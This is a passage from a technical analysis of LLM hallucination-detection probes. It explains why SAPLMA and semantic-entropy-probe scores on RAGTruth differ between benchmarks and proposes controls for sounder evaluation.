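SAPLMA's AUROCs do not show this pattern, so they are better evidence about transfer. They average 0.55 across the six combinations, which is weak, though not every combination is at chance. The best result, 0.65, came from training on summaries and testing on business descriptions, which is higher than SAPLMA's score after training on the descriptions themselves.

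### Why scores on RAGTruth disagree

SAPLMA scores 0.78 on RAGTruth with Llama-3.1-8B in OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues' benchmark, but 0.46 with Llama-3.3-70B in *PARALLAX*. Scores for semantic entropy probes differ in the same way. The table compares the tests, including results from Dubanowska and colleagues.

| | OpenHalDet | *PARALLAX* | Dubanowska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model probed | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-2-7B |
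| Responses judged | New ones by the probed model | Unclear | RAGTruth's original ones by the probed model |
| Labels | GPT-4o-mini | Listed as expert annotation | RAGTruth's human annotators |
| Number of responses | Not given for RAGTruth | 500 in all | 450 for testing |
| SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.70 to 0.75 |
| "SEP" | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The gap in SAPLMA's scores is more likely to come from differences in the tests' tasks than from model size, since probes on larger models generally do at least as well. Hussain and Kantarcioglu list the domain of their 500 RAGTruth responses as news and question answering, and the smaller class contains 153 of them, or 31%. Dubanowska and colleagues' figures show that RAGTruth's six models hallucinated in an average of about 29% of answers to questions, 30% of summaries and 69% of business descriptions. If the 153 are the hallucinated responses, the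 sample probably leaves out the business descriptions, and therefore the shortcut that raises scores on the full dataset.

A fairer comparison for 0.46 would then be SAPLMA's single-task scores with Llama-2-7B, which were 0.57 for questions and 0.60 for summaries. Chance could explain most of that difference. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they tested on 20% of each dataset, which would leave 100 RAGTruth responses. With so few, an AUROC can easily be off by 0.12. However, their confidence intervals on HaluBench are narrow enough to suggest that they scored all 500 responses. That would cut the margin of error to about 0.06 and leave part of the gap unexplained.

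Mismatched labels are another possible cause. RAGTruth's annotators judged responses from six 2023 models, not from Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe Llama as responding freely. If they paired its new responses with the old labels, an accurate response could be labeled "hallucinated", and scores near 0.5 would be unsurprising. If they instead had Llama read the original responses, the labels would be right, but the probe would be scoring text that other models wrote.

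OpenHalDet's 0.78 is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues give one score for RAGTruth as a whole, so SAPLMA could have gained from task type. They also reverse scores below 0.5, but this matters less because it would only turn 0.46 into 0.54. SAPLMA is also a different classifier in each paper, a small neural network in OpenHalDet and a logistic regression in *PARALLAX*.

The disagreement over semantic entropy probes is simpler to explain, because OpenHalDet's "SEP" is apparently an accuracy probe, while the probes in *PARALLAX* learn to predict entropy. In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy scores only 0.51 on RAGTruth with Llama-3.1-8B. Even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would do no better, so the 0.49 in *PARALLAX* is about what one would expect. OpenHalDet's 0.74 is also unusually high for its "SEP", which scores between 0.51 and 0.59 on RAGTruth with the other three main models.

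### Controls for a sound test

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, drew up a list of properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have, and found no existing benchmark with all of them. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with simple rules and linear probes, and testing it on a dataset that played no part in its training or tuning. The failures above suggest several more specific controls:

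- Have people check a random sample of the automatic labels. Word-overlap labels made perplexity look like a good detector on Mistral's NQ-Open answers (0.85), when labels closer to human judgement put it at 0.58.
- Report how well answer length does alone, since it matched semantic entropy in many of Janiak and colleagues' tests.
- Train a classifier on the words of the responses, using the same training and test split as the probe and no reference answers. This would show how much of DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval could come from wording, which TXTEMB cannot do reliably.
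- Use the probed model's own responses, and label those exact responses. Reusing RAGTruth's labels for new text would make a working probe look useless.
- Give separate scores for each task and for each model that wrote the text, next to a baseline that sees only the prompt. A rule that knew only the task scored 0.71 on Llama-2-7B's RAGTruth responses.
- In transfer tests, calculate AUROC from the probe's probabilities. Yes-or-no verdicts can hide a useful ranking behind a badly placed threshold.
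- State what each probe learned to predict, and publish its score for every response. Two different probes share the name "SEP", and only the individual scores can settle whether activation variance really reached 0.78 on RAGTruth.
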